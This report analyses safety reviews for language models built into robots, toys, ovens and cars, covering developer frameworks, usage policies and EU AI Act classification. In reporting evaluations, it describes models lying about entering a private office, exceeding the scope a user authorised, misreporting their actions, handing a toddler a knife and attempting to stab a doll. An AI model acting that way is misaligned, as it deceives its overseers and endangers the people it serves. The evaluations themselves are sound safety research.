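*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, tested how competently language models could direct a robot through household tasks related to delivering butter. It tested the language model separately from the vision-language-action (VLA) model that would handle detailed movements. The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. Models struggled most with planning several movements through a space and with understanding social situations. Versions with extra training for robots did no better. Current models might score much higher, but the result is a reason not to treat a "robotics" label as evidence that a model can handle household tasks.

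Bhamidipaty and colleagues most directly compare what models say with what they do. They tested the five latest generally available Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then in a simulation where the model controlled a robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but in the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, despite knowing or suspecting that it had gone in.

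The researchers designed these scenarios to expose failures, so the results don't imply that a household robot would hand a knife to a toddler 30% of the time. The study also came from Anthropic's fellowship programme and has a coauthor at the company. But Anthropic had little to gain from an unflattering result, and the comparison uses the same models and situations while changing how the models take part. The study supports testing a model again when an integrator gives it control of a robot, even if it answers written questions very well.

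The knife example also shows the limits of physical safeguards. A hard limit on the force of a robot's arm works much like a thermal cut-out and makes collisions less dangerous, but it does not stop the robot from gently handing a toddler a knife. To avoid that, the robot has to recognise both the knife and the toddler, which is the sort of judgment that failed in the simulation. Locking the knives away, or building a gripper that cannot pick them up, would be simpler.

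In September 2026, the organisation Robocurve published RoboHarm, a benchmark in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 each controlled a pair of real robot arms. Each model was repeatedly asked to perform five hazardous tasks, including stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided among models and tasks, that model refused that task every time and almost never refused the others.

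News reports made the result sound slightly worse than it was. The figure in Downing's (2026) headline, *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, cannot be the overall rate, because with 22 refusals the arms could have attempted at most 93% of the tasks. Leong (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*, writes "up to 97%", so the number may describe a single model. Also, a model that recognised the doll as a doll, not a baby, might reasonably have concluded that nobody would be hurt. That excuse is weaker for tasks involving dangerous chemicals. The low number of refusals is a reason to doubt that a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation will also refuse them when it controls a robot arm, even if the requests look harmful in any setting.

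### What tests without the real machine miss

A written test gives the model an accurate description of the scene, whereas a real robot has to work out what is around it using cameras that may be dirty or face a bright window. Its gripper may be worn, the floor may be wet, and people move around. A simulation can include some of these problems, but only if someone thinks to add them. A simulation can also make a model look worse than it is, for example if the model fails to recognise a crudely drawn toddler but would recognise a real one in a kitchen.

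Response time also matters more in a robot than in a written test, where a model gets full marks for deciding to stop even if it takes several seconds to answer. Suppose a robot's model takes one second to detect someone approaching and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. At 1.6 metres per second, a walking speed that safety engineers often assume, the person covers about 2.1 metres in that time. If they first come into view a metre away, they reach the arm before it stops, even though the model makes the correct decision.

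A testing laboratory can measure how long the robot takes to stop its arm by using the actual robot and a dummy on a moving platform, without putting anyone at risk. It would have to repeat the measurement after a model update, because a new version that reasons more carefully may take longer to stop the arm.

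## What AI developers check when others build on their models

A robot maker can repeat its safety tests after a model update only if it knows the model has changed, and the model's developer is often the one who changes it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also decide who gets access to their models and on what terms, so they could require a new safety review without waiting for a law. In practice, they test their models for a few extreme dangers and leave most checks on the finished product to the company that builds it.

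### What sets off an evaluation

All three companies have published frameworks for catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards.

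OpenAI evaluates each of its frontier (most advanced) models before releasing it. It also requires an evaluation when an update is unexpectedly capable, or when a significant change in how people can use an existing model means the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. Its examples of such a change are letting customers retrain the model, adding significant new features and publishing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output.

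OpenAI's framework applies to a new hardware product only if the new use has a plausible chance of reaching one of the framework's thresholds for catastrophic abilities. Putting GPT-4o into a teddy bear is a significant change in the ordinary sense, but the framework would not apply because a bear does not help anyone make a weapon. A machine in a biology laboratory might help someone make one. A model can meet the Critical biological threshold if someone could connect it to equipment and have it make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

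OpenAI may since have changed these rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reported reasons concern cyberattacks, so the revision seems unlikely to add a rule about hardware products such as toys or ovens.

Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of all its publicly available models every three to six months. It publishes an extra analysis between reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Putting an existing Claude model into a lawnmower triggers neither. However, the Anthropic officer responsible for the policy also reviews major contracts, such as partnerships to deploy its models.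 That officer might review a deal with a large carmaker, but would check it against the policy, which covers catastrophic risk and not driver distraction.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It reassesses a later version only if meaningful new abilities or much better performance could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The evaluators also give the model tools and extra computing power to estimate what other people's systems could do with it. They look for threats such as weapons and cyberattacks, but not for everyday hazards such as a robot putting a knife down near a child.

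None of the three frameworks treats a new physical product as a sufficient reason for another evaluation. The frameworks deliberately cover only extreme harms, and all three companies have other policies for lesser ones. The six Therac-25 overdoses would fall far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. They would also fall below the threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules. That threshold is more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

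OpenAI tries to measure the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model, so it tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best tools available. The evaluations also don't measure what a toymaker needs to know, which is how the ordinary version, with its refusals, answers a five-year-old after an hour of play.

Company leaders make the final decisions under OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's framework, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

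### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Checks on the model alone can still protect people who use it in a product. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and the other of whether it correctly reported what it had done.

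Both qualities matter in hardware. A household assistant with permission to turn up the heating should not unlock the back door without permission, or tell the owner that the door is locked when it is open. OpenAI's decision to withhold the model protected the customers of every integrator that would have used it, including integrators that would have tested nothing themselves.

But a model that passed both evaluations could still fail in a machine. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, was less honest in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' robot simulation than in writing. A developer's test of honest reporting is therefore useful to a robot maker, who still needs to repeat it with the robot.

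OpenAI treats dangerous abilities differently from bad behaviour. Its *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, reports that an earlier model called Astra was the company's first to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for the release. For both abilities and behaviour, the company was responding to the model itself, not to where anyone planned to put it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 2026, likewise follows a model through research, internal use and then external release, with no separate stage for a customer's product.

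### Rules for integrators

Usage policies cover the more ordinary harms. An integrator agrees to them to get access to the model, and the developer can withdraw access if the integrator breaks them.

OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18, according to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. These limits do not necessarily apply to products that other companies build with their models. OpenAI lets toymakers use its models in products for younger children but makes the toymakers responsible for the children's safety. Anthropic announced in 2024 that organisations could offer products to minors if they added certain safeguards.

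Google has the strictest rule of the three, because it forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors. Even so, PIRG found at least five toys online that were marketed as using Google's Gemini models. Some toymakers may have used the Gemini name to sell toys that ran on other models, which parents would have had no way to detect. If the claims were true, Google had failed to enforce its rule.

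Some policies set extra conditions for high-risk uses. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in certain sensitive areas, including medicine and the safety components of products. Anthropic's policy at the time required a qualified professional to review certain advice, such as health or legal advice, before it reached a consumer.

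These conditions could affect a machine's design. A driver at night cannot wait for someone to approve a change to the headlights, so a carmaker would have to keep the model from making that decision. But an integrator who agrees to a policy is only promising to follow it, and can accept the terms without showing the developer a test result or even a description of the product.

Developers also monitor how customers use their models. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to help prevent people from using its services to harm minors. A classifier could detect a toy bear describing sexual practices. It would be much less useful in a car, because the text of a request to turn off the lights doesn't show whether the car is moving. A classifier also could not detect that a toy had transcribed a sad child's words incorrectly if it received only the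 transcript.

Monitoring has not always been enough, even for harmful text. OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma bear, only after PIRG published its conversations with the toy. The classifiers may have missed similar conversations in families' homes, or flagged some that nobody acted on.

Suspension works better for toys than for products that people depend on. A child can manage without a talking bear for a week. If a developer cut off a company whose app adjusts insulin doses, patients could lose part of their treatment, so the developer might hesitate even after a serious violation.

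### PIRG's sign-up test

In March 2026, PIRG published a test of how easily a toymaker could get access to a model. Its researchers signed up as developers with five companies. According to Landymore, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about the researchers' plans and requested only basic details, such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how they intended to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

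The researchers then built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* suggests that the three were Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If so, Anthropic's question did not stop them from building the bear. That is not necessarily a failure, since Anthropic allows some products for minors, but the question protects children only if the company acts on the answer.

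| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off an evaluation? | A new frontier model, or a change that could bring a model to a danger threshold | The regular schedule, or a significantly more capable model | A new frontier model, or a later version with important new abilities |
| Is a new physical product enough? | No | No | No |
| Can other companies use the model in products for children? | Yes, if they keep children safe | Yes, with extra safeguards | No |
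| Did the company ask PIRG about its purpose? | No | Yes | No |

The test shows how little the companies ask at the start. It could not show whether monitoring would eventually have caught a real bear, because PIRG's simulated one had no young users. A prototype takes 15 minutes, but manufacturing a toy usually takes months, which gives an AI developer time to check the product. For example, the developer could let anyone experiment freely but ask about the product once an account sends more traffic than a prototype needs.

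Toymakers appear to be getting access to leading AI models, or at least claim to be. NBC News reports that PIRG found more than two dozen toys advertised online as running on such models. FoloToy, one of the companies making these claims, still offered access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models months after OpenAI suspended it. OpenAI told PIRG that the suspension was still in force. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have been lying, opened a new account under another name, or used a model that OpenAI had made public. A new account is an easy way around a ban if the sign-up form asks for little more than an email address and a card number.

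R.J. Cross, who wrote the PIRG report with Rory Erlich, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who says they want to make a product for children. Keeping one would take little effort. A toymaker could lie, but the AI company would then have a clear reason to close the toymaker's account.

### Who should check the product?

Model developers have a reasonable case for leaving this work to integrators. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 4 million developers had built on its platform, and it could not inspect everything they made. Most of those projects probably have nothing to do with hardware, and many are no riskier than a program that summarises meetings. Model developers also lack the equipment to check a toy's microphone or measure how quickly a robot arm stops. The integrator has the product, knows who will buy it, and may not want to show an unreleased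 design to an AI company that could become a competitor.

This is a strong argument against inspecting every product but a weaker one against inspecting a few risky ones. If one in 1,000 of those 4 million developers were making a physical product, there would be 4,000 products to review. At one person-week each, that would take about 80 person-years. OpenAI could reduce this by reviewing only products for children and products that control machinery. It would first have to ask its customers what they were making, which it did not do in PIRG's test.

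Critics think developers are passing on a responsibility they should keep. PIRG's president, Faye Park (2026), argues that AI companies should not outsource child safety to "third-party companies we know nothing about". Cross adds that it makes little sense for companies without a child-safe version of their own chatbots to let anyone with a credit card build one.

The integrator also lacks information it needs to do the job. It cannot inspect the training data or the developer's internal tests, and it may not control when the model changes. Suppose a developer knew that its model's refusals were less reliable in Mandarin than in English. The maker of a toy that sometimes switches to Mandarin by mistake might learn about the weakness only when a parent complained.

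The developer and the integrator could sensibly divide the work according to what each knows. The developer would publish the conditions it had tested and the failures it had found, and announce changes in advance. The integrator would test the complete product with its own system prompt, filters and likely users. The usage policies already give the integrator a similar duty, but they do not require evidence that it has done the work. A developer could ask for the integrator's test report before allowing large-scale use. Reading a report takes far less time than inspecting a toy, and the request would expose companies that had done no testing.

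Anthropic has considered vetting partners whose work requires adjustments to its standard safeguards. Its page of changes to its scaling policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes plans from October 2024 to assess how trustworthy such a partner is and how beneficial its use would be. A toymaker content with the standard safeguards would not need this vetting, even though its product might be more dangerous to a child than any use the process was meant to cover.

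OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the risk of harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, may be best addressed at the level of the system, for example by monitoring after release, rather than by testing the model before release. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to a toy that tries to talk a child out of leaving, because that behavior depends on the toy's instructions and games as well as its model.

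### Fixed versions and retirement

An integrator can avoid some unexpected changes by pinning the model version, which means requesting the same version every time. OpenAI, for example, has offered GPT-4o under that general name and under dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The general name points to whichever version OpenAI currently recommends, while a dated name always points to the same version. If a toymaker uses the general name, its bear's answers could change from one day to the next even though the toymaker has changed nothing.

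Pinning a model version gives the integrator time to repeat its test conversations on a new version before switching, and lets it go back if customers then report a problem. But the developer may still change the filters and classifiers on its servers while the version stays the same, so the integrator should repeat some tests from time to time.

AI developers eventually retire pinned versions, because keeping each old version running takes computing power. Anthropic's practice has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. In April 2025, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would withdraw a preview of GPT-4.5 from its developer platform.

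In three months, a toymaker can repeat several hundred conversations and adjust its system prompt. A medical device maker may need longer if the replacement model requires a new 510(k), because the average decision takes more than three months. Such a company would need to start preparing before the developer announced the retirement, agree on a longer notice period by contract, or already have an FDA-authorised change plan.

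Products also tend to outlast the language models in them. A car may stay on the road for 15 years. If each model version were available for two years, the carmaker would have to replace the model about seven times, and each replacement might need a new safety review. An annual brake test would not detect that the assistant had started telling drivers it was safe to overtake.

The choice of version matters most if the integrator goes out of business. A toy with a pinned version will probably stop talking when the developer retires that version. A toy that uses the model's general name may keep talking as long as somebody pays for the server, but with a model that nobody has tested in it. Silence is the safer outcome for a toy, but a heating system should keep a simple manual control so that the house stays warm when the model is no longer available.

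### Open-weight models

All of these controls depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download and run them. Meta, Mistral and OpenAI have released models this way. A toymaker that uses one does not need an account, so the developer has nothing to suspend and sees none of the conversations. The licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer would have to discover the violation and go to court. The toymaker could also remove the model's refusals, deliberately or by accident, by retraining it.

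The evaluation before publication is therefore the developer's last chance to prevent harm. OpenAI lists releasing a model's weights as a change that can require a new evaluation, and its testers are supposed to consider what people could do by retraining the model. But this evaluation covers the same catastrophic risks as the others, so a model that is useless for making weapons could pass it and still be a poor companion for a four-year-old.

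Open weights also have advantages for safety. The integrator can keep an exact copy of the model it tested, and no developer can replace or retire that copy. The product can work without an internet connection, and an outside reviewer can examine the same model that customers will use years later. A maker of medical devices might prefer an open-weight model for these reasons. The disadvantage is that the integrator has to fix any flaws discovered later, and a company that did little testing before the sale may not do much to fix them.

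Developers cannot enforce a new safety review on their own because open-weight models exist. If OpenAI and Google demanded a test report from every toymaker, careful companies would probably supply one, and some careless ones would download an open-weight model instead. An obligation on whoever sells the product would be harder to avoid because it would apply whichever model was inside. Retailers could help enforce it, and Amazon says it now requires approval for AI toys. Checks by developers would still be worthwhile because they can stop some bad products earlier.

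### When the developer helps to make the product

A close partnership could overcome many of these difficulties, since the developer and the integrator could test the product together. OpenAI's agreement with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, was the obvious candidate. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* that the two companies announced plans in the summer of 2025 to work on a new line of toys. By that December, Mattel had become less enthusiastic about the partnership, Combs reports. Neither company appears to have published a joint safety review. They may have tested privately, or they may never have had a finished toy to test.

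The partnership attracted political attention anyway. In March 2026, two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies were marketing unsuitable AI toys to parents (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026). A published review might have helped answer the senators' concerns or confirmed them.

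A developer that makes its own product cannot leave the safety checks to another company. Google (2026) says it holds launch reviews for its frontier models and for the applications it builds on them. Google DeepMind also ran new safety tests when it adapted Gemini to control robots. Google evidently believes that an application needs its own review even after the model has been approved, at least when Google builds the application. But another company can put the same model into a household machine without Google's application review.

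OpenAI will face the same question with its own hardware. In 2025 it bought io, a company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, to develop new devices. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI may have to update a model's safety report if integrating it into OpenAI's own systems materially increases the risk. This could apply to a device OpenAI makes, but not to a toymaker's bear. The clause concerns only large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, so OpenAI would need a separate product review to find out whether its device distracts drivers or gives bad advice to children.

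## EU law: when a new purpose makes a new regulated product

EU law puts most safety duties on the company that sells the finished product, so a toymaker cannot avoid them by switching to an open-weight model. The main EU law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, distinguishes a model, such as GPT-4o, from an AI system, which a company builds with the model and sells. The Act's most detailed rules are for high-risk systems. The company responsible for such a system must manage its risks, test its accuracy and robustness, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, a pre-sale check that the system meets the legal requirements.

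Under the AI Act, putting a language model into a product triggers a conformity assessment, a new safety review of the finished system, only if that system counts as high-risk.

### The two conditions

Under Article 6(1), an AI system in a product is high-risk if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product.
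2. The listed law requires a third party to assess that product, usually an officially approved testing organisation called a notified body.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. A system used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Few companies sell a language model as a safety device, so the classification usually depends on the consequences of the model's errors.

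The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret failure broadly to include wrong outputs, late responses and a gradual decline in performance. The danger must still be more than theoretical in the particular product. The rules can apply whether the AI runs inside the product, works as a remote service or arrives in a software update, so a company cannot avoid them by keeping the model on a server.

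Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has officially recognised. The Commission's draft treats these products as meeting the condition about third-party assessment, even if the manufacturer assesses them itself. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this covers more products than businesses may have assumed.

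The Omnibus lets these manufacturers keep assessing themselves only if they also follow standards or official specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), only one harmonised standard for such systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management. That is a separate duty from those requirements, so a manufacturer that had to comply today would probably need a notified body.

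### Who is responsible for the system

The AI Act calls the responsible company the provider. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If a lift maker used a general office chatbot to control the doors, the lift maker would become the provider, even though it had not trained the model. Mills (2026) warns in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that companies using other firms' AI can take on a provider's duties in the same ways.

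For toys, gas appliances and most other listed products, Article 25 also makes the product manufacturer the provider of a high-risk safety component that it sells under its own name. A toymaker that builds a chatbot from a rented model is responsible for the chatbot from the start because it has created a new system, even if it has not changed the intended purpose set by another provider.

A company's contract terms are only part of the evidence about a system's intended purpose. If the terms forbid high-risk uses but the advertising encourages them, the system may still be high-risk, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

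### What the model developer must tell the integrator

Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to give integrators documents that explain the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the intended tasks, acceptable uses, input formats, information about the training data and how the model can interact with outside hardware or software. It does not specifically require the results of tests with children or in different languages. Most free open-source models are exempt, so a toymaker that downloads a small one may not get these documents.

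If the product is high-risk, Article 25(4) also requires the integrator and its suppliers, including the model developer, to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the integrator needs to comply. If a company turns someone else's finished system into a high-risk one, the Omnibus requires the original provider to disclose known limitations and failure modes and to allow access for testing. Breaking either duty can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

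These rules could give integrators much of the information they now lack. But the original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) has no such exception for a rented model. It also covers open-weight general-purpose models, though it is hard to see how a developer could sign an agreement with a toymaker when it doesn't know the toymaker is using its model.

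### When an update needs another assessment

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system, after it goes on sale, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that the assessment covered. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after such a change.

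Suppose a notified body has approved a toy bear, classed as high-risk, for telling stories. The toymaker's documents allow newer versions of the same model to be installed if they pass 1,000 test conversations. An update that followed this plan would probably not be a substantial modification. Adding homework lessons probably would be, because it changes the bear's purpose. Replacing the model with another company's, outside the plan, would be a substantial modification if it affected compliance.

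This resembles the FDA's change control plans, but the US threshold is whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, while the EU definition depends on whether it affects compliance. Under the EU definition, a toymaker may have to test a new model thoroughly just to find out whether it needs a new assessment.

Official guidance on this question was still in preparation in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper on how the Act should handle systems that change frequently. The rule does not cover a bear that was never high-risk, so a company could replace the bear's model every month without a new assessment, unless a change made the bear high-risk.

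### A talking toy

Toy safety law is on the Annex I list, and the Commission's draft treats toys as meeting the third-party condition. Whether a toy bear with a chatbot is high-risk therefore depends mainly on whether the chatbot is a safety component. The draft's only example of AI in a toy that is not a safety component is a system that recommends music.

A toy bear that tells a five-year-old how to light a match is more dangerous than one that picks the wrong song. The European Commission counts wrong outputs as failures. Its draft also counts psychological trauma as harm to health if it significantly affects a person's ability to do ordinary activities. On this reading, the Kumma bear that PIRG tested in 2025 would probably have been high-risk.

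FoloToy could have replied that Kumma was only for entertainment and that the language model had not malfunctioned. It could also have cited the July amendments, under which a convenience feature is a safety component if its failure "would" endanger health and safety, whereas the earlier draft often uses "could". A regulator might answer that the whole bear is an AI system and a toy, so it doesn't matter whether the chatbot is a safety component, but the draft does not settle this.

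Lawmakers considered taking toys out of the high-risk class altogether. The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation reports in *5Rights’ Coalition help secure EU ban on nudifying AI but gaps remain* that toys stayed in after it and other groups objected, but it warns that the narrower definition of a safety component may still leave gaps. One likely gap is emotional attachment, which can develop even if the bear works as its maker intended.

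The new Toy Safety Regulation, adopted in November 2025, addresses this more directly by including children's mental health in the basic requirement that toys be safe. Manufacturers must consider the relevant risks in a safety assessment before sale. Because the requirement does not depend on a malfunction, it could cover a child's attachment to a toy as well as the toy's bad answers. But the regulation applies only from August 1, 2030. Until then, toymakers follow a 2009 directive that protects children's health in general terms and predates chatbot toys.

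Two other parts of the AI Act can apply to a toy even if its chatbot is not a safety component. Article 5 already bans AI that exploits a child's age to distort the child's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a toy that pressures a child into doing something dangerous, but probably not one that gives a careless answer. A toy that infers emotions from a child's voice could also be high-risk under Annex III, a separate list of sensitive uses.

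### An oven assistant

An oven assistant's high-risk status may depend on whether the oven is gas or electric. If a company builds the same language model into a gas oven and an electric one, and a wrong command could start a fire in either, the model would be a safety component in both.

Gas appliances have their own EU law, which requires a notified body to examine the design, so the gas oven would be high-risk. An electric oven with Wi-Fi falls under the rules for radio equipment, which let the manufacturer assess electrical safety itself, whether or not it follows harmonised standards. Its radio functions might need outside assessment, but the Omnibus excludes products from the high-risk class if they need that assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The electric oven would therefore probably not be high-risk, even though its assistant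 could cause the same fire.

A Wi-Fi front-door lock would probably escape for the same reason. The Commission recognises in its draft that AI in a smart lock may endanger people, especially children and vulnerable users. But both conditions must hold, so serious danger is not enough without a third-party requirement.

A manufacturer can also design the gas oven so that it falls outside the class. In the draft's example, an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently is a safety component if the appliance is designed in such a way that a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. If independent controls reliably prevent those outcomes, the same AI system may not qualify. The rule therefore gives manufacturers a sensible incentive to install a cut-out that works whatever the assistant does.

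The draft is less helpful on assistants that a different company sells. An oven maker that builds a language model into its oven is clearly responsible for the model. If the oven's owner later connects it to Alexa+, it is unclear whether Amazon's assistant becomes a component of the oven or remains a separate system that sends it commands.

### A car assistant

The AI Act treats vehicles differently from toys, radio equipment and gas appliances. Those products are in Section A of Annex I, so the Act's high-risk requirements apply to them directly. A car's AI system can also be high-risk, but cars are in Section B, so the carmaker follows vehicle law instead of the Act's detailed requirements.

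An assistant that only suggests restaurants is unlikely to be a safety component, but one that can turn off a moving car's headlights probably is, unless a separate control blocks the command. Similarly, under the Commission's draft, lane assistance is a safety component if it could steer the car into a collision, even if the carmaker offers it to make driving more pleasant.

Article 109 of the Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed vehicle safety rules for such components. It does not by itself require carmakers to test anything. Vehicle approval law, including UN Regulation 156, still governs software updates.

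The Omnibus also moved machinery, which includes many robots, to Section B. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. The regulation itself takes effect on January 20, 2027, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026).

The table shows how the two conditions apply to the toy, the ovens and the car.

| Product | Is the AI a safety component? | Does the third-party condition hold? | Likely result |
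|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot bear | Disputed | Yes, under the Commission's draft | Unclear |
| Electric oven with Wi-Fi | Yes, if a wrong command could start a fire | Probably not | Not high-risk |
| Gas oven | Yes, if a wrong command could start a fire | Yes | High-risk |
| Car assistant that suggests restaurants | No | Yes | Not high-risk |
| Car assistant that controls headlights | Yes, unless a separate control blocks dangerous commands | Yes | High-risk, but under vehicle law |

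### The compute test for modified models

A company that changes the model itself may also become the provider of a new general-purpose model, with duties such as documenting its training. The AI Act does not specify how large the change must be. In 2025 the Commission proposed a test based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

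Embedding a model unchanged involves no training, so it could never meet this test. Ordinary retraining also falls far short. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model with 100 billion weights, which would put the threshold at 10^25 operations. A toymaker then retrains the model on 10,000 children's conversations of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each. This takes 6 × 10^18 operations by a common estimate of six operations per weight per token, which is less than a millionth of the threshold.

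The test is reasonable for deciding who should document a model's training, because the toymaker knows little about the original data. But it is a poor measure of safety, because a little retraining or one sentence in the system prompt can greatly change how the model behaves. Article 25 is more useful for hardware because its rules depend on the purpose and possible dangers of the finished system, however little the model has changed.

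### The position in December 2026

The high-risk rules for AI in products do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them to August 2, 2028, partly because the standards were late. The main dates for the products discussed here are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| December 13, 2024 | General Product Safety Regulation |
| August 2, 2025 | Model developers' duty to inform integrators |
| August 2, 2026 | Duty to make clear to people that they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious |
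| December 9, 2026 | New Product Liability Directive |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the products listed in Annex I |
| August 1, 2030 | New Toy Safety Regulation |

A company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a product type and model by August 2028 can also keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A toymaker could therefore launch a bear in July 2028 and keep selling it for years. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the bear's language model counts as a significant design change. If it does, the toymaker has a reason to keep an outdated language model. Otherwise, the exemption could cover a bear that behaves quite differently from the original.

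The classification guidelines are also unfinished. The consultation closed in July, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which covers news to November 24, reports no final version. The draft predates the Omnibus, so the Commission needs to revise its account of safety components. Even the final text will not bind the courts. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), in the part on general principles, acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

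### General product safety and liability

Consumer products outside the high-risk class must still be safe under the General Product Safety Regulation, which fills gaps left by more specific laws. A safety assessment under the regulation must consider vulnerable users, such as children, and whether the product can learn or change. The regulation's preamble also refers to a definition of health that includes mental well-being. An authority could therefore try to use the regulation against a harmful chatbot toy before 2030.

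The regulation is less useful as a trigger for review. Under its own rule, a company that substantially modifies a product, including by digital means, becomes the manufacturer, but that rule does not apply to products with their own harmonised EU safety laws, such as toys and connected ovens.

The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Someone who suffers harm has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Liability Handover* (2026) argues that the directive turns a regulatory risk into a risk of lawsuits just as the EU delays its AI rules.

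Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after sale from an update under its control, or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. If a carmaker approves a new model and the assistant then turns off the headlights on a dark road, the carmaker cannot defend itself by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory. The model developer may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, takes on the manufacturer's liability.

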